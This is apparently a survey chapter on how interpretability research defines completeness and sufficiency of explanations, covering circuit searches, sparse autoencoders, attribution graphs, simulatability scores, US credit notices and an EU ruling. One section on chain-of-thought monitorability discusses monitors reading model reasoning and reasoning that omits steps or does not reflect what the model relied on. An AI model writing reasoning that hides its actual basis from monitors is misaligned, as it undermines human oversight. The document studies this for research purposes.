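Researchers can search for these senders in two ways. Noising starts with the ordinary text and replaces one component's output with its output for an altered text, such as one with a different name. Denoising starts with the altered text and restores one component's original output. If a change affects the result, the search counts that component as part of the circuit. For a gate with two senders, changing one at a time gives:

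| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both senders | Neither |
| OR | Neither | Both senders |
| ADDER | Both senders | Both senders |

Some searches leave each unimportant component corrupted as they go. When two components feed an OR gate, corrupting the first makes the other essential, so such a search keeps only whichever it tests second. Most circuit searches use only noising, so they tend to miss backups.

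Chen and colleagues run the noising and denoising searches so that both return the same number of edges. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. If one search returned many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges would get the wrong label.

They applied this to three search methods on GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' task and two others, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting a circuit found by the combined search harmed the model more than deleting a noising circuit of the same size, though the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For one method on Wang and colleagues' task, pairs of 5,000-edge noising circuits differed by about 510 more edges on average than pairs of combined circuits. OR gates almost always joined components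 with the same function, as one would expect of backups, whereas AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

The deletion result follows partly from how denoising selects components. It selects those that keep the output corrupted while everything else has its original value, which is almost the same as deleting the circuit from a working model. Chen and colleagues use the deletion test because a small sample of subsets K may be unrepresentative, but the loan example shows that the test can miss an omitted backup.

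The combined search can also miss one. The circuit {x1, x2}, made up of income and the guarantor, still gives approval when collateral is corrupted. When income and the guarantor are corrupted and collateral is restored, the lender still refuses. The circuit therefore satisfies both halves of the combined objective without collateral. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, but here the OR gate feeds an AND gate.

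### Provable circuits and four grades of minimality

Tests on a sample of inputs can't rule out failures on other inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software to prove that a circuit C stays close to its model G over a continuous range. Their input guarantee is

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of the chosen inputs

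where the ablated components have fixed values and δ is the permitted error. Their patching guarantee instead keeps each chosen input fixed and lets the ablated components take every combination of values that they could have for some input in a given region. To check either one, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network and have the software search for a violation. They report that tiny changes to the input can break circuits found by sampling, whereas their own circuits come with a proof. Their experiments used image networks that are standard in research on verification.

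For the approval of (1,1,1), the set {x1, x2} has the patching guarantee with no error, because the lender approves whether x3 is 0 or 1. The set is a minimal sufficient reason in the form of a circuit. But it leaves out collateral (x3), so even a proof of faithfulness doesn't establish completeness.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example is a network with six components: v1 outputs x2, v2 and v3 both output x1, v4 and v5 both output x1 XOR x2, and v6 always outputs 0. The network takes the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the result is always x2. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it gives the right output for every input.

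| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It contains at least one component that it can't lose | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | It can't lose any single component | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | It can't lose any component or group of components | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} fails the third requirement because removing v2 and v3 together leaves a faithful circuit, {v1}. As with sufficient reasons, this can happen only when adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful, and adding v2 to {v1} does. Stronger grades also take more computation to find. For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows with log n, while finding a locally minimal one by repeated passes may take about n² checks. Each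 check can be slow.

None of the four grades matches minimality as Wang and colleagues define it. The loan circuit with all three features meets their criterion but is only quasi-minimal here, because it would still be faithful without the guarantor. Searching for a small faithful circuit therefore tends to remove the backups that completeness requires.

Combining several minimal circuits doesn't always solve the problem either. In the XOR example, {v1} and {v2, v4} share no components and each gives the right output, but together they always output 0.

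### Completeness in a circuit for in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how a language model learns invented labels from examples in its prompt. A prompt might contain pleasant sentences labelled "foo" and unpleasant ones labelled "bar", followed by a new sentence. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in units called nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. Most of their results are for Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, and they repeated many of the tests in two other models.

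To test their circuit, they kept the heads they had named, along with the late MLPs, and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the position where the model answers. When they used averages over ordinary text as replacements, the margin collapsed whether they kept the named heads, a random set of heads, or no heads, so the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. When they used values from similar prompts with the same pair of labels, the named heads did much better than random ones.

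In that version of the test, Gao and Gao report that 79 heads keep about 60 per cent of the margin. Their resample ablation figures work out at 49 per cent for one kind of label and 59 per cent for another. They later added 110 heads they had found using ordinary words as labels. The resulting 189 heads had a larger margin than the intact model, by 0.89 nats where the model had 0.55, and by 1.26 nats where it had 1.14. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

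The result does not support so strong a conclusion under Wang and colleagues' definitions. Their faithfulness gap counts a margin that is too large as a failure, and by that measure the 189 heads match the model less closely than the 79 do. Gao and Gao say the margin is too large because many of the removed heads act as "brakes" that hold the answer back. If so, the circuit has everything needed to choose the right label but lacks components that affect the size of the margin. The test also left every earlier position in the prompt intact, so it covers how the model reads stored labels but not how it stores them.

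Gao and Gao also use "completeness" to mean that groups of heads chosen on one set of prompts keep their function on new ones, and they found that the groups do. Ablating the heads that read the labels lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on new prompts, while ablating random heads hardly changed it. No single head is essential, since the most important one accounts for only 0.14 nats, so they describe whole populations of heads instead of a minimal set.

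### Feature dictionaries as very large concept sets

A single head or neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so even a complete list of them may be hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore break activations down into learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as

activations = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

where b is a constant, each vᵢ is a feature's direction, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the fᵢ at 0. The list of directions is called a dictionary.

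A dictionary is in effect a very large set of concepts that nobody named in advance. The activities fᵢ are its concept scores, and adding up the directions takes the place of Yeh and colleagues' decoder. But that decoder is trained to recover the right label, while a sparse autoencoder is trained to recover the activations.

A common measure of how much a dictionary captures is "loss recovered". A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next word. Let L be the loss of the intact model, L_rec the loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_abl the loss when they are ablated. Then

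loss recovered = (L_abl − L_rec) / (L_abl − L)

Like the completeness score, the fraction of loss recovered is 1 for performance as good as the model's and 0 for performance no better than the baseline. A very bad baseline can inflate it. Suppose the loss is 3 for the intact model, 3.2 with the dictionary's reconstruction and 8 with ablation. The dictionary then recovers 96 per cent of the loss, although an increase from 3 to 3.2 might make the model noticeably worse.

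Makelov and colleagues proposed more specific tests in 2024 and applied them to the task with Mary and John. Their sufficiency test replaces activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checks whether the model can still do the task. Their necessity test replaces the reconstruction with an average activation, keeps the reconstruction error, and checks whether performance falls as far as it does under mean ablation.

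These tests can miss a backup as well. Suppose a dictionary for the loan model has features for income and the guarantor but none for collateral. For simplicity, assume the average activation is 0. For the applicant (1,1,1), the reconstruction is (1,1,0), which gives approval, and the error is (0,0,1), which gives refusal. The dictionary passes both tests even though collateral is entirely in the error.

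### Scores for attribution graphs

A transcoder is a similar dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP in one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active for each word or word fragment.

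The strictest test of sufficiency is to replace every MLP with the transcoder and check whether the model still makes the same predictions. For the 18-layer model, the most likely next word stayed the same for about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident.

Ameisen and colleagues then add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder missed on a particular prompt. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly, so matching outputs no longer shows that the explanation is complete. The explanation is more complete when less of the calculation passes through the error nodes.

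To measure this, they draw an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next words. An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. They ignore the signs of the contributions and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length is

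B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues calculate from this:

- The completeness score is the share of nodes' incoming edges that come from features or words of the prompt instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.
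- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels all the way from the words of the prompt through features, without starting at an error node.

If a chain runs from a word through two features to the output, and each feature and the output get 20 per cent of their input from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because some influence is lost to errors at each of the three steps.

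On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for transcoders with 10 million features:

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, which are close to the two replacement scores. This is only rough evidence, because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

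Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out steps that the model takes. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph contained seven Copenhagen features in a row, and the cross-layer graph moved them all to the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model builds its answer in several steps, the cross-layer version misrepresents its mechanism. A higher replacement score may therefore come partly from a less faithful description.

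Imitating the original model more closely doesn't guarantee a better completeness or replacement score. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained one set of transcoders further so that a GPT-2 model using them would predict more like the original. The difference in predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the dictionary with the highest completeness and replacement scores had a slightly larger reconstruction error than one of the others.

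### Error nodes and fixed attention

A full attribution graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it, and everything they remove counts as error. For one prompt, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) goes further and credits only features that its method has sorted into groups. Ameisen and colleagues explain their findings with small diagrams that often omit necessary but dull features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. They deliberately don't score these diagrams for that reason, so a reader who sees only a diagram can't tell how complete it is.

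Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what caused them. Lindsey and colleagues report that many graphs contain too many error nodes for researchers to follow the important circuits. An error node might hold a small inaccuracy or a whole mechanism that the transcoder never learned.

A graph with few errors may also describe the replacement model better than it describes the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test of individual connections, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature.

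Both scores also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues fix these patterns at the values they had on the original prompt, so the graph shows what information moved but not why it came from one position rather than another. In one example, the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect its main effect was on the attention patterns.

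The same choice would leave out an essential part of Wang and colleagues' circuit. The S-inhibition heads help the model choose "Mary" by turning the name movers' attention away from "John". With attention fixed, an attribution graph for that sentence would not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary", even if its completeness score were 1.

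## When does an explanation tell its reader enough?

An attribution graph can have a high completeness score and still be too large for anyone to follow. Some definitions are therefore based on what a reader can work out from an explanation. The reader may be a person or another model, and may have to infer how the system works, what it will output or why an answer is right.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how well people understood a program that recommends songs. They varied the explanations' soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). Nauta and colleagues call these properties correctness and completeness. "The lender refuses anyone without a verified income" is sound but incomplete. "The lender approves anyone with a verified income" is unsound, because the lender refuses (1,0,0).

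The program compared each participant's favourite artists with the habits of 200,000 users of a music service. It picked artists that the 15 most similar users listened to, and then 100 decision trees voted on which songs to play, using features such as tempo and loudness. The 17 participants, none of whom had studied computer science, heard up to eight songs each and received explanations on paper. After every song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. Their score for understanding was the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, rescaled to 0–10.

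| Soundness and completeness | How the paper explained the song | Similar users shown | Flow chart of the whole process | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the top four scores |
| Both medium | One tree trained to imitate them | 10 | No | Mostly near the bottom |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Among the worst |
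| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the medium version to do best because it seemed the easiest to understand. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Participants with highly complete explanations named, on average, 5.5 features that the program used and 4.6 that it didn't, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the other participants. High soundness by itself made almost no difference to these counts, and people's understanding of how the program chose artists was worse where soundness was higher.

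With only four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The design also can't fully separate the two properties, because the only group with low soundness had high completeness. That group may have understood the choice of artists well because of the flow chart, not because the song explanations were simple. Scoring also matters, because a participant who described the program as following a single path through one tree lost credit even if the paper had shown only one tree.

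The three lowest ratings of trust came from the group with single-feature rules, whose explanations had low soundness. Readers also had trouble recognising completeness. Everyone received a full list of the features the program could use, yet every participant at some point assumed it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One read the list several times and then asked whether the program considered lyrics.

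### Predicting the output

Simulatability is the extent to which an observer can predict a model's outputs. Testing it is simpler than scoring what people say about a system, which is slow. If the observer predicts better with an explanation than without it, the explanation seems to have conveyed something about the model.

An explanation can pass this test by stating the answer. If the lender explains every approval with "approved" and every refusal with "refused", a reader can predict all the lender's decisions from the explanations. Such explanations are also sufficient in the statistical sense.

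Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, try to correct for this. Their observer is a language model trained to predict another model's outputs. It makes three predictions for each case: one from the input and the explanation, one from the input alone and one from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, they say that it leaks the output. They then calculate

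LAS₁ = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone, for explanations that leak

LAS₀ = the same difference, for explanations that don't leak

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the observer predicts every output correctly with the explanation and 60 without it, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, it predicts 10 correctly with the explanation and 12 without it, a loss of 10 points. Its overall accuracy with explanations is 90 per cent, but the LAS, which averages the changes in the two groups, is only (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5 points. Without splitting the explanations into groups, the gain would be 18 points, mostly because leaking explanations are common.

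Hase and colleagues compared explanations by people and by four kinds of model on two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and judging how two sentences are logically related.

| Who explains | Questions: accuracy | Questions: LAS | Sentences: accuracy | Sentences: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Model that explains its chosen answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 100.0% | 4.3 |
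| Model that explains without using its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| Model that explains first, then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Model that explains every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

On the questions, the explanations with the highest accuracy have a slightly negative LAS. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about four points either side, so they may have helped or hurt the observer a little, but they clearly helped less than the accuracy suggests. A model that explains without using its own answer can mislead the observer, because its explanation may support a different answer.

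Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time on the questions and 97 per cent on the sentences. This is unsurprising, since a good reason for an answer usually makes the answer easy to infer. The correction only keeps the leaking cases from dominating the average.

It therefore doesn't stop a bare answer from scoring well. If every explanation is just "approved" or "refused", all of them leak the decision. The gain in the leaking group is then the share of decisions the observer could not have predicted from the application, and that share may be large.

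To test whether a language model could substitute for a human observer, three of the researchers made the same predictions for 600 cases. Their judgments of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the model's, but the correlation for whether an explanation helped was only 0.29. Paid volunteers' ratings of the explanations were only weakly related to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. Asking readers whether they like an explanation may therefore reward leakage, which LAS tries to discount.

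### What does the explanation add to the answer?

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare an explanation with a sentence they call vacuous because it combines the question and answer without giving a reason. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

Let y be the answer, r the explanation and b the vacuous sentence. Two language models learn to predict y. One, g, reads both r and b, and the other, g′, reads only b. The score is

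REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log 1.6, or about 0.47. A score of 0 means the explanation did not change the probability, and a negative score means the explanation lowered it. The average of these scores estimates how much information about the answer a certain family of models can extract from r when the models already have b.

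REV needs the restriction to a family of models. The vacuous sentence includes the answer, so an ideal reader would already be certain of it, and no explanation could add information. REV gives positive scores only because real models don't always recover the answer from the sentence. The score may therefore depend on how well g′ recovers the answer as well as on how informative the explanation is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different evaluator models can give different scores.

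In practice, the measure still does what LAS doesn't. On a set of everyday questions with good human explanations, LAS gave quite high scores to vacuous sentences, while REV gave them low ones. These are the average REV scores for other explanations of the same questions:

| Explanation | REV |
|---|---|
| Written by people for the correct answer | 0.79 |
| Written by a model given the correct answer | 0.78 |
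| Written by a model after choosing its answer | 0.58 |
| Written by a model before choosing its answer | 0.56 |

People judged how much the explanations added for 230 of these questions and ranked the four kinds in the same order, whereas LAS reversed the last two. Chen and colleagues also tested 250 explanations by the language model GPT-3. REV matched people's judgements of whether an explanation supported the answer in 80 per cent of cases.

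A high REV score doesn't mean that the answer or the explanation is true. When GPT-3 and another model, LaMDA, wrote out reasoning before answering, LaMDA had the higher average score, 0.99 to GPT-3's 0.92, but it was right only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-3. REV also doesn't test whether the model used the reason it gave. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan might learn a great deal from a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how the lender decided.

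### Coverage of written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought and hope people can monitor it for signs of dangerous plans. Those people need more than a correct prediction of the answer, because the steps may show what the model is trying to do.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define coverage as whether the text contains all the reasoning that its reader would need to reach the same output. The reader is someone with the expertise of the person who set the task, and must not have to supply any non-trivial step. They score coverage from 0 to 4, separately from legibility, which is whether that person can follow the text. Their instructions to the rater include examples about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and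 4:

| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cites Pythagoras's theorem and works out √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same argument in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the arithmetic without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Gives only √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the full argument, then wrongly rejects it, but still answers 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

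Stating the answer raises an explanation's coverage much less than its simulatability. Wrong turns don't lower coverage either, as long as the necessary reasoning appears somewhere. This suits monitoring, because a reader can still see a dangerous plan that the text later contradicts, but it would suit a proof poorly.

The rater is itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a check, Emmons and colleagues deleted steps from good texts, which lowered the coverage scores while legibility often stayed high. They then rated five models on hard questions in science, mathematics and visual puzzles, using only correct answers so that the scores wouldn't reflect confusion on questions that were too difficult:

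| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The exceptions are more informative than the averages. Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step without marking the step as a guess, and some of DeepSeek-R1's texts left out most of the calculations. A second rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar scores, but it may miss the same problems as the first. Emmons and colleagues also warn that a rater's ability determines which steps it treats as too obvious to state. A strong rater could fill a gap that a human reader could not.

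High coverage doesn't establish faithfulness. Suppose a language model applies the lender's rule to (1,1,1) and writes that the applicant has a verified income and a guarantor, which is enough for approval. This text has full coverage even if the model relied on her collateral. Emmons and colleagues limit their test to hard tasks because they think a model must use its written steps to succeed at them, whereas on an easy task it may add the steps afterwards. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes it is enough to establish how well an observer can use the text to identify what they are looking for, without establishing faithfulness.

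Meek and colleagues (2025) measure verbosity, meaning whether the text lists every factor needed for the task. If the list of factors for the loan task contains all three features, a text that mentions only income and the guarantor omits one, even though its reasoning is enough to reach the right decision. Verbosity is closer to completeness, in the sense of leaving nothing out, while coverage is closer to sufficiency.

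All five models that Emmons and colleagues rated date from 2025, and their scores may not carry over to newer models trained in other ways. Outsiders often can't check this because they need the original reasoning, not a summary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning text is and how much it helps a monitor. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no developer disclosed all four.

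### Credit notices in the United States

Credit law sets its own standard for telling a reader enough. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must state the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules sets no fixed number, but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Under the same interpretation, the notice must include every principal reason, and the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

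Shanklin and colleagues, who use these notices as their case study, identify two purposes for them. Lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct errors or improve their applications. Lenders must still give reasons when a complex model makes the decision, even though the federal regulator withdrew its guidance on such models in 2025 and changed its discrimination rules in 2026.

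The rules don't say how to rank reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed to group related features into factors, compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and name the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues show how this can fail an applicant whose risk score is raised by four factors:

| Factor | Effect on the risk score | Shapley value | Drop if corrected alone |
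|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4, only together with high credit use | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 4, only together with short history | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of high credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

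Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in general. When either of two factors would be enough for the penalty, this method, like occlusion, gives credit to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes count against the Shapley ranking in some cases, but they don't offer a rule to replace it.

The guidance on the reference profile is firmer. One method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Wells Fargo's illustration instead uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Someone who narrowly missed approval needs to know how she fell short of the pass mark, and a comparison with an excellent applicant may direct her to something she didn't need to improve.

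A notice can list every relevant reason for a decision without showing the reader what would change it. The loan applicant with none of the three features could receive a notice that lists her unverified income, her lack of a guarantor and her lack of collateral. These reasons are accurate, and there are fewer than four. But she couldn't learn from the notice that verifying her income and adding either a guarantor or collateral would be enough to get the loan.

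### The European right to an explanation

In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit inadequate. European data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

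The Court held that, to satisfy this right, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step of the automated decision in detail is not enough on its own, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

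A printout of all a network's parameters would therefore fail, although it is perfectly complete by Gilpin and colleagues' definition. The lender's rule is also a formula, but it fits in a sentence, so the lender could disclose all of it and still be clear. For a model with thousands of parameters, the company has to leave details out to be clear.

The Court suggested that one way to do so is to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This would give the applicant with none of the three features the information that the American notice could leave out.

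## How do the other definitions compare with concept-set completeness?

A set of concepts has a high completeness score when a decoder can predict the correct label from them about as accurately as the model does. The other definitions differ in what the explanation must recover, for which inputs, which test it must pass and how much error it may have. They also differ in whether the explanation must be small or intelligible.

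| Definition | What it must recover | Over which inputs | Test | Tolerance | Must it be small? | Must it be intelligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive completeness | Output minus baseline output | One input at a time | Add up the attributions | None | No | No |
| Sufficient reason | The decision | One input, with every possible value of the other features | Proof or exhaustive search | None | Yes, no feature can go | No |
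| δ-sufficient set | The decision | One input, with random values of the other features | Estimate a probability | Failure rate up to 1 − δ | Usually | No |
| ERASER's sufficiency | The probability of the predicted class | One input at a time | Delete the rest and run the model | A matter of degree | No | No |
| Concept-set completeness (η) | The correct label | A validation set | Train a decoder and run the later layers | A matter of degree | No | No, the search adds this separately |
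| Circuit completeness | The behaviour, even after the same parts are missing from circuit and model | A set of prompts | Ablate components | A small average gap for every subset K | No, minimality is separate | No |
| Simulatability | The model's output | A test set | An observer predicts the output | A matter of degree | No | Only enough for the observer to use it |
| Coverage | The reasoning needed for the answer | One question at a time | A rater looks for missing steps | A score from 0 to 4 | No | No, legibility is separate |

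The size column matters because, without a limit on size, an explainer can pass most of these tests by returning the whole input or the whole network.

### Income and a guarantor under five definitions

Suppose the explanation for the loan is verified income and a guarantor, {x1, x2}. The definitions disagree about whether it should also include collateral.

| Definition | Verdict on {x1, x2} | Verdict after adding collateral |
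|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason for approving (1,1,1) | It is one | It isn't one, because it is no longer minimal |
| ERASER, deleted features set to 0 | Best possible scores: sufficiency 0, comprehensiveness 1 | The same |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0,0) | 5/6 of the output | All of the output |
| Circuit, ablated features set to 0 | Faithful but incomplete | Faithful and complete |
| Concept set, chance at 5/8 | η = 2/3 | η = 1 |

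The sufficient reason and the completeness score differ because they cover different inputs. A sufficient reason only has to hold for applicants who have both features, and the lender approves all of those. The completeness score covers all eight applicants. Two of them, (1,0,0) and (1,0,1), have the same income and guarantor entries but get different decisions, so any decoder must be wrong about one of them.

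ERASER and the circuit definition both set features to 0, but they remove different combinations. ERASER removes everything except the pair in one test and only the pair in the other. The circuit test also removes the guarantor alone, which reveals that collateral is missing from the pair.

The Shapley values of the pair sum to only 5/6, even though the pair alone produces the full output. Shapley values divide credit among all three features, and in one of the six orders in which the features can be added (income, collateral, guarantor), collateral secures the approval. The missing 1/6 is collateral's share, not the probability that income and a guarantor fail to secure the loan, which is 0.

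Tolerance can change the verdict too. With δ at 0.7, income is enough by itself, so the pair is no longer a minimal reason.

### Which definitions imply others?

If the output is a function of the concept scores, any two inputs in the data with the same scores get the same prediction. A local sufficient reason guarantees this for only one combination of scores. In the loan model, applicants with both a verified income and a guarantor are always approved, and applicants without a verified income are always refused, whether or not they have a guarantor. Applicants with a verified income but no guarantor can get either prediction.

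If nobody in the data had collateral but no guarantor, income and guarantor would determine every decision in the data, and η would be 1. But income without a guarantor still wouldn't be a sufficient reason for refusal, because a sufficient reason must also hold for possible applicants who aren't in the data.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is sufficient for every input. If the concepts are the features themselves and every input can occur, this is the same as the output being a function of the concept scores. They prove that such a set must include at least one feature from every set of features whose change could alter some prediction. Changing collateral alone can reverse the approval of (1,0,1), so {x1, x2} can't be a global sufficient reason. This result identifies collateral as the missing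 feature, whereas an η of 2/3 shows only that something is missing.

With an ideal decoder, η is at least 1 whenever the output is a function of the concept scores. η can also reach 1 when the output is not a function of those scores, because it measures accuracy against the correct labels rather than the model's outputs. For example, income alone scores 1 for the model that ignores collateral, although income doesn't determine that model's decisions.

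A sufficient reason preserves the decision no matter what values replace the other features. It therefore passes every preservation check on the decision, and the same features form a faithful circuit for that input. A rationale that passes the check under one replacement rule may not be a sufficient reason. For example, when deleted features are set to 0, even an empty rationale preserves a refusal. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) likewise concludes that sufficiency under deletion is always achievable but can be vacuous.

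*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows that logic-based explanations, such as sufficient reasons, have natural equivalents in the theory of actual causes. Its definitions also account for the model's confidence, whereas sufficient reasons guarantee only the decision.

Additive completeness has no such connection to concept-set completeness. ConceptSHAP values add up to the completeness score of the full set, not to any output. Adding the values for a smaller set of concepts doesn't give that set's completeness score either. Among the three loan concepts, income and guarantor have values of 7/9 and 1/9, which add up to 8/9, but the pair has a completeness score of 2/3 because part of their credit comes from combinations that include collateral.

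### How often do inputs with the same explanation share a prediction?

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, provide a link between sufficient reasons and the completeness score. They treat an explanation as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra" for a photograph that a model classifies as savannah. If e(x) is the explanation of input x, their two measures are

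consistency(x) = Pr( f(z) = f(x) | e(z) = e(x) )

sufficiency(x) = Pr( f(z) = f(x) | e(x) is true of z )

where z is a random input from the distribution on which people will use the model. Averaging over x gives a score for the whole explanation system. Consistency covers only the inputs that receive the same explanation. Sufficiency covers every input of which the explanation is true, even if that input receives a different one.

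Suppose the lender explains every approval with "income verified" and the refusal of (1,0,0) with "no guarantor and no collateral". The approvals have a consistency of 1, because only approved applicants receive that explanation. Their sufficiency is 3/4, because (1,0,0) also has a verified income. Consistency can therefore be perfect just because the choice of explanation reveals the decision. A selector can reveal the answer in the same way, through its choice of which feature to show.

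The names can be confusing because sources sometimes use different names for the same test. DFKI's catalogue is the online version of *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review that groups similar metrics from 362 papers. One of the catalogue's two tests of sufficiency is what Dasgupta and colleagues call consistency.

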